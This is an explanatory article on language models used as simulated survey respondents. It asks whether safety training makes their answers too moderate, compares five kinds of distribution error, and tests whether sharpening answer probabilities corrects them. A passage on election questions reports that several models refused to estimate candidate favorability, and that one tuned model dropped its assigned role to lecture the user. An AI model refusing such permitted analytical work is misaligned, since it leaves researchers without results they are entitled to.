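# Moderate answers from safety-tuned language models, and whether sharpening their probabilities corrects simulated survey respondents

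## Simulated respondents and the claim that safety training mutes them

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey question as a described person would. A researcher gives the model a short description of someone (the persona) and a question with answer options, then records its answer. Repeating this for hundreds or thousands of personas produces an artificial sample, also called a silicon sample or a synthetic survey. Users want to test a questionnaire before paying for real interviews, guess how the public will react to a message, or, in some cases, skip the real interviews altogether.

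The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023). In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) credit that paper and a 2023 paper by Gati Aher and colleagues with making the method popular. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They took participants in the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of US voters, and turned each one's race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and other traits into a first-person backstory. Then they measured the probability GPT-3 gave each candidate's name as the next words after "In 2016, I voted for". Averaged over the sample, the probability of a Trump vote was 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the real participants. For Romney in 2012 the figures were 0.391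 and 0.404. For Trump in 2020, an election later than GPT-3's training data, they were 0.472 and 0.412.

Simulated and reported votes also matched closely person by person, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The match was poor for pure independents, with a correlation of 0.02 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues called the property they were testing "algorithmic fidelity", meaning how well the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They did not expect the model to reproduce any particular individual.

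One complaint about language models newer than GPT-3 is that the people they simulate are too mild. A popular explanation is that training models to be safe and polite causes this, and the simple arithmetical remedy offered with it is to sharpen the model's answer probabilities.

### From a prompt to an answer distribution

A short prompt of the usual kind might read:

> You are a 52-year-old woman living in Ohio. You finished high school and you usually vote Republican. How much confidence do you have in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety? Reply with one number: 1 = a great deal, 2 = only some, 3 = hardly any.

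Real prompts differ mostly in how much they tell the model about the person. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has tested personas that specify age, sex, race, education, income bracket, state and party leaning, asking them whether they approve of Donald Trump's handling of the presidency. It flips the order of the answer scale at random, as it does for its human respondents. Bang and colleagues also include how closely the person follows politics, which values matter to them, and where they disagree with their party.

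Given such a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Since the prompt asks for a digit, the researcher can look up the probabilities of "1", "2" and "3" and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives the model's answer distribution for that persona and question. In the open models that Bang and colleagues used, the option digits had over 99 percent of the probability on average, so the rescaling discarded very little. If the distribution for the woman from Ohio is 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, the mode (the option with the highest probability) is "only some", and a researcher who draws a single answer at random from that distribution has a 30 percent chance of getting "a great deal".

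Other ways of getting a distribution can give different results. One is to run the prompt many times and count the answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes two more: telling the model to write 30 sampled answers as one string of digits, and telling it to state a percentage for each option. Stated percentages tend to resemble human data more closely in shape, but they describe a group, and the model may answer quite differently when it has to pick an option. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated percentages with option probabilities on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion study. Averaged over three models, the two methods gave different most likely answers on 37 percent of the questions.

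### One persona and a whole population

The 0.30 for the woman from Ohio is a statement about one described person. A pollster wants something else, the topline, which is the share of a whole population choosing each option. Argyle and colleagues set out the step from one to the other. If *V* is an answer and *B* a backstory, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories B.

The model supplies the first factor, the probability of the answer given the backstory. The second factor, how common each kind of person is, has to come from outside the model, because people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any electorate. So the researchers took their backstories from a nationally representative survey. With one persona for each survey participant, the formula reduces to averaging the personas' distributions.

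The same average can come from very different individual probabilities, which matters for any correction. For example, two simulated publics of 100 personas can both have a topline of 30 percent for "a great deal". In the first, 30 personas give that answer with near certainty and the other 70 almost never do. In the second, every persona gives it with probability 0.30. When asked again, the same 30 personas in the first public give that answer, while in the second a new random set of about 30 does. The first public is more lifelike because, as Bang and colleagues point out, real respondents mostly repeat their answers when interviewed again. A correction that works on each persona's probabilities would barely change the first public but could change the second greatly.

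The human reference distribution, meaning the shares of real respondents who chose each option, exists only for groups, because a survey normally records one answer per person and no probabilities. A researcher can therefore check a topline directly, but can check a single persona's distribution only indirectly, for example by interviewing the same people twice.

### Base models, safety-tuned models and filters

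*Out of One, Many* used a base version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. It had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it angry or partisan, and it would continue a strong Republican's sentence the way such sentences tend to continue.

Almost nobody talks to a base model today. Developers train it further, first on instructions paired with good answers, then on preferences. In preference training, people or another AI model compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred sort of answer more probable. The two common versions are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF). The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes them as standard parts of building a language model. A safety-tuned model is one that has been trained this way to be helpful and to avoid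 harmful or partisan answers.

The political effect of tuning is clear when a model answers without a persona. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model gave neutral text, covering several points of view, in response to all 84 of its political prompts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families on political statements. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 percent in the base version to 22.1 percent in the tuned version for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama, and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. Playing a strong Republican is a different task, and the tuned models may or may not be as neutral when they do it.

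People often use "safety filter" to cover both filters and safety training. Strictly, a safety filter is a separate system that checks the prompt or the output and blocks or replaces what it catches, without changing the language model. Safety training changes the model itself, and therefore its probabilities. The term "guardrail" is equally loose. Rogers and Zhang (2025) use it in *A bias towards neutrality?*, their study of how safety measures affect the labels that language models assign to data.

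In survey work, blocked answers are easier to detect than muted ones, and they need a different remedy. Suppose a filter blocks every "hardly any" in the earlier distribution of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. About ten of 100 answers go missing, which the researcher can count, and the other 90 still split one to two between "a great deal" and "only some". If safety training instead moves the distribution to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, all 100 answers arrive and are valid, and nothing in the file shows that they are milder than they should be. Rescaling cannot restore an answer that a filter has removed, because there is no probability left to rescale, so a researcher who wants that answer has to get round the filter. A muted answer keeps a smaller share of the probability, which rescaling can at least adjust.

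Muting looks like the more relevant of the two in practice. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) note in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* that language models rarely refuse to simulate an opinion. They told several models to answer as a man or as a woman and to rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups. On claims about abortion, where women in their human sample showed more concern than men, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral produced no significant difference between the sexes. Neumann and colleagues suggest that this may be an "implicit refusal", in which the model complies with the prompt but avoids showing the disagreement, and that a guardrail against biased portrayals could suppress real differences between groups. Both explanations are conjectures, and the older GPT-3.5 instead exaggerated the gap between men and women on several topics.

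### Synthetic polling in 2026

Simulated respondents are no longer just a technical matter for a few political scientists. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, counts "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers", and is baffled that anyone thinks simulated samples are a good idea. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, describes for the *New Statesman* how synthetic voters have spread through British opinion research. Money explains much of this growth. Fewer people now answer pollsters, so each completed interview costs more. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. By comparison, the first of the three studies in *Out of One, Many* cost $29 in GPT-3 fees.

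The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave the method a public test. A political-science series on forecasting the elections included *Polling Without People* by Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), on whether personas can mimic respondents in pre-election polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covered 14 Senate races. For the margin between the two parties, the root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for same-day averages of ordinary polls. Verasight sells ordinary polls and has an obvious interest in that result, but the Pew Research Center also reached a negative verdict in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026).

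Missing strong opinions are a particular problem for campaigns. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* by Karpas (2026), a podcast transcript, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab describes an "average persona effect", in which language models imitate typical behavior well and outliers badly. Novelli adds that outliers matter a lot in politics because they influence other people and can shift opinion. A party that tests a message on a simulated public without them will miss the reactions of the voters most likely to oppose it or spread it. In the same transcript, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, worries about a loop in which politicians learn from AI what the public thinks and then repeat it back to the public.

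### A chain of three claims

The proposed explanation and its remedy make up a chain:

1. Simulated respondents lack the strong opinions that real respondents hold.
2. Safety training is the cause.
3. An exponent restores what was lost. Raising each answer probability to a power above 1 and rescaling, an operation known as sharpening, makes the answers decided again.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) has a clear example of simulated respondents giving more moderate answers than real ones. Asked about federal oversight of vaccine safety, 43 percent of real respondents reported a great deal of confidence. Three models put 5, 14 and 28 percent of their simulated respondents in that category, and one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, put 86 percent in the middle category. The same study also shows the opposite error on another question. Asked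 whether vaccines are safe, 26 percent of real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, but GPT-5.4-mini placed nobody in that category and 68 percent in strong agreement.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) states that safety-tuned agents in social simulations often suppress realistic partisan and conflictual behavior. It distinguishes this from a tendency towards the average that a model may have picked up from its training text before any safety training. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) also treats the narrowing of simulated answers and the effects of safety training as separate patterns, which leaves open how much of the narrowing comes from safety training.

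As for the third link, Bang and colleagues sharpen their personas' answers so that a persona gives the same answer when asked twice. They do not claim that this undoes safety training.

Each step of the argument can also fail on its own. Strong opinions might be missing for reasons unrelated to safety training, and an exponent could still help, though the explanation for why it was needed would be wrong. Or safety training might be the only cause and the exponent might still fail, because sharpening favors whichever option already leads, which for the woman from Ohio is "only some".

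## Measuring which kind of error is present

Before correcting anything, a researcher can test whether simulated respondents lack strong opinions. The test requires real answers to the same question, with the same options, from people who resemble the personas. In the strictest design, the researcher builds each persona from one real respondent and uses that person's own answers as the benchmark. Comparing question by question also helps, because a model can be too mild on one question and too extreme on the next, and the two errors cancel out in an average.

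Repeating a simulation can't replace comparing it with real answers. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets alongside it with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Over time, the synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's answers. Adding simulated respondents also does little to reduce error; in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, going from 500 to 5,000 cut it only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

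How a researcher draws the answers also affects the comparison. Suppose every persona in a sample has the same distribution as the woman from Ohio (0.30, 0.60 and 0.10). Averaging the distributions gives a topline of 30, 60 and 10 percent. Many researchers instead set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0. The model then always gives its most likely answer, and the topline is 0, 100 and 0 percent. The personas look far more alike in the second topline, although the underlying probabilities are the same.

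### Five errors

A simulated sample can go wrong in at least five ways, often in several at once:

- Flattening: the model spreads probability more evenly over the options than real people do. The most popular option gets too little and the least popular ones get too much.
- Pull to the middle: probability moves from both ends of the scale to the moderate options.
- Over-concentration: one option gets too much, wherever on the scale it lies.
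- Shift: answers move towards one side, for example from opposition towards support.
- Missing answers: the model refuses, or a filter blocks the output, so some personas have no valid answer.

Flattening and a pull to the middle can have opposite effects on the number of strong answers. A perfectly flat distribution over five options puts 40 percent of answers at the two ends, which is more than many real publics have. Flattening therefore removes strong answers only where more than 40 percent of real respondents give them. For example, if 60 percent strongly agree and 10 percent strongly disagree, moving halfway to a flat distribution reduces the share at the two ends from 70 to 55 percent.

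### Five measures, tried on an invented question

Let *p*ₖ be the share of real respondents who choose option *k* on a scale from 1 to *K*, and *q*ₖ the simulated share. Five measures cover most of what a researcher needs:

- The end share is *q*₁ + *q*_K, to compare with *p*₁ + *p*_K. It counts strong answers directly.
- The mean shift is the simulated mean minus the human mean, divided by the human standard deviation. Its sign gives the direction of the shift.
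- The variance ratio is the simulated variance divided by the human variance. Below 1, simulated people differ too little.
- Entropy is −Σ *q*ₖ log₂ *q*ₖ, in bits. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, 2.32 bits for five options, if the answers are spread evenly.
- The Wasserstein distance is Σ |*Q*ₖ − *P*ₖ|, summed over *k* from 1 to *K* − 1, where *Q*ₖ and *P*ₖ are the shares choosing option *k* or lower. It is the average number of scale steps by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

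In an invented example, 100 real respondents answer a question with options from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). Of the respondents, 15 choose option 1, 20 option 2, 30 option 3, 20 option 4 and 15 option 5. The table compares their answers with five simulated samples, each with one of the errors.

| Sample | Answers 1 to 5, per 100 | End share | Mean shift | Variance ratio | Entropy (bits) | Wasserstein distance |
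|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 15, 20, 30, 20, 15 | 30% | – | – | 2.27 | – |
| Flattening | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 40% | 0 | 1.25 | 2.32 | 0.20 |
| Pull to the middle | 4, 16, 60, 16, 4 | 8% | 0 | 0.40 | 1.66 | 0.52 |
| Over-concentration on "strongly support" | 0, 0, 20, 20, 60 | 60% | +1.11 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Shift towards support | 5, 15, 25, 25, 30 | 35% | +0.47 | 0.90 | 2.15 | 0.60 |
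| Missing answers ("strongly oppose" blocked) | 0, 20, 30, 20, 15 (15 missing) | 18% | +0.28 | 0.66 | 1.95 | 0.35 |

The real answers have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.6, since 30 percent of them lie two steps from the mean (0.30 × 4 = 1.2) and 40 percent lie one step away (0.40 × 1 = 0.4). In the sample with a pull to the middle, the variance is 0.08 × 4 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.64, so the variance ratio is 0.64 / 1.6 = 0.40. The over-concentrated sample has a mean of 4.4 and the same variance, 0.2 × 1.96 + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.64.

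Two samples with the same variance ratio can have opposite faults. Where 30 percent of real people give strong answers, one sample has 8 percent and the other has 60. A researcher who knows only that the variance is too low cannot tell whether the simulated public is too mild or too extreme. The end share distinguishes the two cases. The mean shift does too in this example, but it would not if the over-concentrated answer were at the human mean.

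The Wasserstein distance equals the difference in means (in scale steps) when all the movement is in one direction, and exceeds it when some answers have moved in opposite directions. In the over-concentrated sample, both are 1.40. The pull to the middle has a distance of 0.52 but no difference in means.

Entropy ignores the order of the options, so it is useful alongside the variance. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, found a case where the two measures gave different results. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, a six-question personality scale without any information about the person it was playing. It put 60 percent of its answers on the midpoint and the rest on options 1 and 5. Its entropy averaged 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 in a panel of 2,058 real people, yet its variance was comparable to that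 of the other conditions. Similarly, 20, 0, 60, 0 and 20 answers to the invented question give a variance of exactly 1.6, the human value, but only 1.37 bits of entropy.

These all measure the topline. They don't record how certain each persona is, and that certainty determines whether an exponent can have any effect. To measure it, the researcher needs the model's answer probabilities or repeated answers from the same persona.

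### Evidence of too much agreement

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Suchecki and Florès drew 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini with 31 characteristics: country, nine facts about the person's life, and 21 answers about personal values. The models then answered 15 questions on politics, trust, immigration, climate and other topics, and Suchecki and Florès compared each answer with the real respondent's.

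Averaged over the 15 questions, the most popular option accounted for 46.5 percent of Gemini's answers and 45.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 29.8 percent of real respondents' answers. Both models' answers were more concentrated than the humans' on 14 of the 15 questions. The researchers ran Gemini at temperature 0, which by itself can make a sample's answers look more alike, but GPT-5-mini ran at its fixed default temperature of 1 and its result was almost the same.

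Its personas' answers also varied little between runs. Suchecki and Florès asked 1,000 of the personas every question three times, and the variation between runs was 12 percent of the human variation that the 31 characteristics left unexplained. Sharpening would therefore have changed the answers little. In the Gemini sample, the model always gave the most likely answer, which is equivalent to sharpening with an infinitely large exponent, and the results were still far from the human distribution.

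Total variance gave a much more flattering picture. Gemini's was 87 percent of the human variance on average and GPT-5-mini's was 62 percent. Splitting the variance into two parts, one that the persona's characteristics predict and one that they do not, shows what the totals hide:

| Share of the total human variance | Real respondents | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the 31 characteristics | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
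| Not predicted | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Simulated people with similar descriptions gave answers that were far too alike, while those with different descriptions gave answers that were too far apart. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. A real person who values following rules may or may not think that obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, but the two views were much more closely linked in the models' answers. On the obedience question, the variance due to the persona alone was about 1.2 times the total human variance in both models. Gemini's total variance exceeded the human total on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on two. The simulated public was more divided than the real one on these questions, which is hard to explain if the models generally mute opinions.

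The Pew Research Center found a similar combination in an experiment with digital twins, which are simulated respondents that each stand in for one real person. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Overall variance can be low even when group differences are exaggerated, if the members of each group agree closely enough with one another. Pew also compared low, medium and high settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. The twins matched real people's answers at similar rates under all three settings (Suchecki and Florès), so more reasoning is not an obvious cure.

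In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey. They described each person by 14 demographic facts and had the model answer as that person 30 times at temperature 1. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration and whether acts such as theft, divorce or abortion are ever justifiable. They did this twice, once with the questions in separate prompts ("slow" sampling) and once with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt ("fast" sampling). In both versions, the simulated answers had a lower standard deviation than the human answers on every question. On average, the simulated standard deviation was 24 percent of the human one with slow sampling and 23 percent with fast.

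Those percentages are probably too low. For fare dodging on public transport, for example, the slow sample has a mean of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 0.38 on a scale from 1 to 10. Whole-number answers with a mean of 1.44 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.50, so the published values seem to be calculated from each persona's average over its 30 runs, which hides variation between runs.

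The problem of moderate answers hardly affects the questions where variation vanished. On theft, bribery, benefits fraud, wife-beating, terrorism and two other kinds of violence, the simulated mean was 1.00 and the standard deviation 0.00, because practically every persona said "never justifiable". Real Singaporeans mostly agreed, but their mean was 1.33 for theft (standard deviation 1.11) and 2.51 for benefits fraud (standard deviation 2.20). The simulated answers are already as extreme as the scale allows, and they lack the more lenient respondents. Sharpening the probabilities with an exponent above 1 would leave these answers unchanged.

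Simulated respondents have also been nearly unanimous on some contested political questions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of over 60,000 US adults. The personas included age, gender, race, education, income, state and party registration. The model gave almost the same answer for every respondent on what the US should do about the war in Gaza and on the 2024 presidential vote, but it was right 95 percent of the time about whether the person was registered to vote.

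Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested a method that combines real and simulated answers, giving the simulated ones more weight the better they track differences between people. The best weight was zero for 40 of the 133 questions, including seven of the nine on Gaza and five of the eight on Ukraine. They suggest that safety training may discourage models from expressing partisan preferences, but they did not test this explanation. Even if they are right, this would be an unusual kind of muting, because a vote for one candidate is no milder than a vote for the other. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, sharpening can only remove the few exceptions.

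### Why a model might favor the most common answer

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, propose a reason for this agreement that does not involve safety training. ("Das Man" is Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd.) Suppose 80 percent of a group holds one belief and 20 percent the other, and a model has to guess the belief of an unknown member. If it guesses in proportion to the real shares, it is right with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If it always names the majority belief, it is right with probability 0.80. In general, if *p*ₖ is the share of the group that holds belief *k* and *q*ₖ is the probability that the model guesses it, the chance of a match is Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ. This cannot exceed the largest *p*ₖ, and the model reaches that limit by putting all its probability on the most common belief. A model rewarded in training for matching people would therefore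 learn to leave out minority opinions. Li and colleagues call this the accuracy-optimization hypothesis.

The argument is sound for that reward, but base models learn from a different one. Text prediction rewards the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so the best strategy is to reproduce the real shares, 80 and 20. If the hypothesis holds, it therefore fits the later stages of training better than the first.

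Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on two questions from the American National Election Studies, one about abortion and one about unauthorized immigrants. They built 395 personas from sex, race, education and religion and read the answer probabilities directly, which avoids the temperature problem. They measured disagreement with the variation ratio, which is 1 minus the share of the most popular option. They report severe homogenization, worse for immigration than for abortion.

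Their accuracy figures also suggest over-concentration. On immigration, with groups weighted by size, all four models had a 0.55 chance of matching a real person's answer. A model that exactly reproduced each group's distribution of answers would have scored only 0.45, and one that always gave the group's most common answer would have scored 0.59. The models beat a perfect simulation on this measure because accuracy rewards over-concentration. Choosing a correction by its match rate alone therefore favors over-concentrated answers.

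On the abortion question, adding religion to the persona changed the leading answer. When the persona specified at most sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mainly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, which half of the real respondents chose. Once the persona included religion, the leading answer became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which 23 percent of real respondents chose. Sharpening would therefore strengthen a different answer depending on whether the persona included religion.

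### Evidence of milder answers

There is also good evidence for the original complaint that models give too few strong answers. The clearest case in the European data is interest in politics, where respondents could say that they were very, quite, hardly or not at all interested. Among real people, 20.1 percent were not at all interested and about 12 percent were very interested. The end share was therefore 32 percent for real people, compared with about 15 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for GPT-5-mini. Only 0.1 percent of the model answers were "not at all interested", while "quite interested" made up 79.7 percent of Gemini's answers and 88.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's. Because the leading option is a moderate one, an exponent above 1 would give it even more probability and make the error worse. GPT-5.4-mini's answers about vaccine oversight have the same problem.

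Simulated answers about the death penalty in Singapore, like those about theft, varied too little. Their standard deviation was 0.64, compared with 2.99 for humans. They clustered around the middle of the scale from 1 to 10, with a mean of 5.39 that was not far from the human mean of 4.70, whereas the simulated answers about theft lay at the end of the scale. Simulated attitudes to homosexuality were much closer to the human pattern, with 70 percent of the human standard deviation in the slow sample.

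The mean alone can be misleading on such questions. Lam and colleagues asked whether immigration leads to social conflict, with 0 for yes, 1 for hard to say and 2 for no. The means nearly matched, at 0.89 for humans and 0.91 for the simulation, but the standard deviations were 0.87 and 0.23. The human figures imply that roughly 44 percent answered yes, 23 percent found it hard to say and 33 percent answered no. If the simulated standard deviation describes averages over 30 runs, it has two possible explanations. The personas may have nearly always answered "hard to say", which would be a pull to the middle, or each may have switched between yes and no from run to run, which would be flattening. Only the individual runs could show which happened, and sharpening could help with flattening but not with a pull to the middle.

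The best evidence of flattening comes from Verasight, again an interested party, which found that its simulated respondents were closer to a 50/50 split than real respondents in every party group. The error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It was only 6.6 points for the whole sample because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The Pew experiment found exaggerated group differences instead, but both results could be true because they come from different systems and questions.

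An exponent can change such a split only if the individual personas are undecided. Other work has found overly broad answer distributions within a single persona, which supports the idea that personas are undecided. Experiments on belief updating have found a bias towards neutral positions, and ratings that models state directly tend to cluster near the center of the scale, although one comparison found too many extreme predictions.

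### Shifts and missing answers

Errors of direction are common too. In the European data, the average simulated answer was 0.44 human standard deviations away from the average real one for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini, and both models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. The simulated respondents were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change, more in favor of redistribution and less inclined to value obedience than the real ones. GPT-5-mini's also scored more than one standard deviation higher on believing that people are fair and helpful. Suchecki and Florès note that this pattern resembles models' known tendency to give socially desirable answers, but they do not claim that this tendency is the cause. Raising the probabilities to an exponent cannot move a persona's most probable answer to the other side of the scale, so sharpening adds to the error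 where that answer is wrong.

Missing answers from the models were rare. Gemini gave 209,982 usable answers out of 210,000, and GPT-5-mini gave 209,999. About 11 percent of the 14,000 real respondents lacked a valid answer to at least one of the 15 questions, nearly always because the human answer was missing. The prompt listed only substantive options and told the model to pick one, so the model had little chance to say "don't know". A filter that blocks answers is not a plausible explanation for any errors in these samples.

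### What remains of the first claim

Simulated respondents lack strong opinions on some questions but not others. They lack them on interest in politics and probably on the death penalty, but not on theft or obedience. The samples more consistently lack the less common answer, which may be a strong one, like having no interest in politics at all, or a lenient one, like tolerating a little benefits fraud. This is better described as over-concentration than as muting, and sharpening makes over-concentration worse. An exponent below 1 spreads the probabilities out, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Lee and Wang raised the temperature, which has the same effect, the unconditioned personas' answers still varied far less than people's. Giving the personas one real person's answers to another personality questionnaire raised the entropy from 1.24 to 2.01 bits with no change in temperature.

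A researcher with human data can start by comparing the end share and entropy of the simulated answers with the human values. If both are too low, the simulated answers are concentrated on a moderate option, and an exponent above 1 will concentrate them further. If the end share is too low but the entropy is too high, flattening is a possible cause. Sharpening is then worth trying, as long as the strong answer is still the most likely one among the personas who should give it.

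## Finding out whether safety training is the cause

When simulated respondents give too few strong answers, safety training is an obvious possible cause, because developers openly train their models to be balanced on politics. As the first section described, tuned models answer political questions more neutrally when they have no persona to play. But they may not do so when playing someone who doesn't want to be balanced.

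### How training could produce moderate answers

In preference training, a balanced reply on a contested topic has an advantage if the raters disagree. If half of the raters lean left and half lean right, a one-sided reply might please 90 percent of one half and 10 percent of the other, which is 50 percent overall. A reply that treats both positions fairly might please 70 percent of each half, which is 70 percent overall.

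In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes defining neutrality by this kind of approval. The neutral answer to a controversial question is the one that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their own view, with equal approval on both sides. Stray offers this as a goal for developers, but ordinary ratings could push a model in the same direction without anyone planning it.

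Developers also plan for moderate answers. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave, states that Claude "should err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions". The blog post *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes this passage to help explain why the document mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions to avoid the “woke AI” label*, Claude's training rewards answers that Anthropic considers neutral, so the policy affects the model's probabilities directly. Anthropic also measures its models' political even-handedness, and Roytburg (2025) reported on the score of its then-newest model in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*.

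OpenAI has similar aims. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how it intends its models to behave. The press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes a test of political bias that OpenAI linked to the Model Spec. The test counts it as a fault if ChatGPT acts as though it has political opinions, covers a contested topic one-sidedly or amplifies a user's emotional political language. OpenAI's reason is that people use ChatGPT to explore ideas, which "only works if they trust ChatGPT to be objective". A realistic simulation of an angry partisan would have to do all three things the test counts as faults.

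Developers also include refusals of unsafe or offensive requests among the example replies used in training. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* that this can lead a model to refuse other instructions or to lecture the user about whether a topic is acceptable.

Election questions often trigger refusals. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses answers that several models gave almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompts asked what percentage of voters would have a favorable opinion of each candidate. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable percentages for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Claude 3 Haiku answered about Trump but not about Harris, and one of its frequent replies included "I aim to avoid making partisan predictions or influencing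 political outcomes."

Parikh and colleagues conjecture that deliberate guardrails caused these refusals, but they had no versions without guardrails to compare. All nine models that did answer about Harris overestimated her favorability, with a median of about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the polls. So refusals need not come with moderate answers, and the models that answer may not be representative.

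Developers can influence a model's answers without changing the model by putting a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before everything the user writes. Meta's recommended system prompt for Llama 2, which Rogers and Zhang reproduce, included an instruction to make responses "socially unbiased and positive in nature". A researcher who runs an open model can leave such a prompt out, which is worth trying before blaming the training.

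Finally, a tuned model may fail to stay in its role. Lyman and colleagues asked models to complete a sentence in which a person states an opinion about some group. One tuned model instead thanked the person for being honest and introduced itself as "a respectful and inclusive AI". This failure is easy to spot in free text, but not when the model must reply with a single digit, because the persona's answer and the assistant's answer then look the same.

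### A lower reward works like a fixed factor

The usual form of preference training balances a reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(x) be the probability of answer *x* before training, π(x) its probability afterwards, r(x) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities that maximize

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

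The second sum is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions move apart. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the standard solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check it, one can rewrite the whole objective as β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π*(x)). The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

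If strong answers earn a reward that is lower by *d* than moderate ones, the formula multiplies the odds of a strong answer against a moderate one by exp(−d/β), whatever those odds were before. When *d* is 0.98 times β, the factor is 0.375. The distribution for the woman from Ohio was 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The two outer answers fall to 0.1125 and 0.0375, while "only some" stays at 0.60. Rescaling the three numbers to sum to 1 gives 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, which is the muted distribution in the first section's example of safety training.

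The same factor affects some personas much more than others. A persona that gives a strong answer with probability 0.98 and a moderate one with probability 0.02 still gives the strong answer with probability 0.95 after training. This kind of muting therefore mostly affects personas that were already undecided. To undo it, one would have to multiply the probabilities of the strong answers by 8/3 and rescale, which requires knowing which answers count as strong.

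Preference training can also narrow a model's output when raters have no dislike of strong answers. Suppose that raters prefer typical-sounding answers, so that the reward rises with the logarithm of the old probability: r(x) = c · log π₀(x). Then exp(r(x)/β) equals π₀(x)^(c/β), and the new probability is proportional to π₀(x)^(1 + c/β), which is sharpening with α = 1 + c/β. In this case, training has already sharpened the probabilities, and sharpening them again as a remedy would make the narrowing worse.

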